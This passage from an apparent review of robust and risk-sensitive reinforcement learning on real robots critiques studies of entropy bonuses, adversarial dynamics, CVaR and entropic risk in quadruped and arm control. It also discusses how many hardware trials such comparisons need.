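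The hardware test included no controller trained without the entropy bonus, because none that Bok and colleagues tried moved the arm safely and stably. They suspect that those controllers had explored too little in training. This supports the bonus as an aid to learning rather than as protection against model error. The arm's entropy weight was 0.0001. The reward subtracts the squared distance in metres, so this weight equals the penalty for missing by 1 cm. Even a weight this small could affect accuracy on a task that requires millimetre precision.

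In *Learning-Based Robust Control*, Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026) add an explicit adversary to MaxDiff, a method that rewards a robot for making its movements through the state space more varied. The adversary can change the learned dynamics within a KL limit at every step. On HalfCheetah, their controller reached its goal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 6 for MaxDiff. On the real Franka arm, they show two example runs, one with an obstacle and one without, but no baseline comparison.

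The way the adversary's limit is set complicates the comparison. Jesawada and colleagues set it to the KL divergence between a distribution centred on the desired state and the predicted next state. This divergence is large whenever the robot is far from its goal, however accurate the model is. Their policy avoids actions with a large limit, so the rule also steers the robot towards the goal, which could explain part of the improvement. Their sensitivity test fits this explanation. Over five trials of an obstacle task, success was 100% both with the default limit and without the adversary, although the average cost was 1.87 times as high without the adversary. Multiplying the limit by 100 cut success to 60%, because the robot headed for the goal and gave less weight to obstacles.

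### A robot that learned on flat ground

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) used SAC with automatic temperature adjustment to train Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, directly on the real machine. After about two hours and 400 attempts on flat ground, the robot walked at 0.32 metres per second.

The robot then walked up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and went down steps, none of which it had met in training. It succeeded in all 10 repetitions. It also recovered in 10 out of 10 tests when someone pushed it backwards or sideways. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

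Haarnoja and colleagues attribute this robustness to entropy maximization, but they tested no other learned policy on the robot. At a similar speed, the learned gait used a wider stance and held the body lower than the manufacturer's trotting controller did. Both features would make a robot harder to tip over, whether or not entropy maximization produced them. The motor settings, chosen to keep movements soft and safe, may also have helped the robot absorb bumps.

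In simulation, the SAC policy withstood sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons, while the best PPO policy from 1,000 training attempts withstood 130. Haarnoja and colleagues only "suspect" that the entropy bonus caused the difference, and the algorithms also differ in other ways.

Later work weakens the case that entropy is especially important for learning to walk. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) describes robots that learned to walk on grass, loose ground, forest trails and mattresses in about 20 minutes. The method combined a standard algorithm with regularization, and several kinds of regularization worked well in simulation. The robots trained on the real terrain, so the results show fast learning but don't test tolerance of a wrong model.

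### CVaR and entropic risk on hardware

Researchers have also tried risk-sensitive policies on real robots. In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) used CVaR at level 0.5 to train a controller for the four-legged Aliengo robot. They report that the robot coped with difficult terrain, shifting loads and strong pushes without cameras or other external sensors.

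Shi and colleagues added rare penalties to the simulator so that a policy trained with CVaR would have risks to avoid. For example, a robot that rolls more than 1 radian to the side loses 100 with probability 0.0001 at each step, an average loss of 0.01. CVaR at level 0.5 can at most double the probability of any outcome, so it raises this average to at most 0.02, while following the commanded speed earns up to 5. The added penalties can therefore explain little of the robot's caution. The lower half of its ordinary returns, which includes runs with falls, probably mattered more. They also randomized the simulator, which may account for some of the success on hardware.

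Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, address the choice of α. They trained a set of policies on flat simulated ground, each with a different α. On the robot, a bandit algorithm tries the policies and increasingly uses the one with the highest returns, while still testing those whose returns are uncertain. In eight altered simulations, the risk-aware policy's returns were nearly twice those of PPO, both on average and in the tail. On a real Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, the bandit algorithm settled on the best policy for unfamiliar terrain within two minutes.

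This replaces a guess about model error with a measurement, but the robot has to try every policy, including some that may make it fall. The training objective also differs from what its name suggests. Training maximizes each policy's mean return subject to a minimum CVaR that follows a moving average of the value-at-risk. Since CVaR can't exceed the value-at-risk, a policy whose returns have stopped improving generally can't meet the constraint. The weight on the constraint then rises to its cap, and the method in effect maximizes a fixed mixture of the mean and CVaR.

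*Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) added entropic risk, which is based on exponential utility, to policy-gradient methods and tested them on a real robot learning a badminton stroke. The aim was to avoid policies that do well on average but occasionally perform terribly. This protects against bad outcomes that arise by chance in the task the robot is learning. A test of protection against model error would have to change the task after training.

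### What a few runs on a robot can establish

A real robot exposes a policy to every error in its simulator at once, including errors that nobody thought to list. A success shows that the policy tolerates that combination of errors on that machine, but not which errors were present or how large they were. Nobody can therefore check whether the errors fell inside the set that α, θ or λ defines.

Comparing two policies takes more runs than most of these trials included. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 70%, an experimenter needs about 62 runs of each policy. Conditions also change as batteries drain and joints warm up, and pushes by hand vary. Mixing runs of the two policies in random order keeps these differences from favouring one of them.

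Searching for the worst disturbance on the real robot would make it fall many times and probably break it. The experimenter can instead search in a simulator, separately for each policy, and then reproduce the most harmful disturbances on the robot. For Minitaur, that would have meant finding the direction and timing of the push that most easily toppled each simulated gait, then applying the same push to the real robot running that gait.
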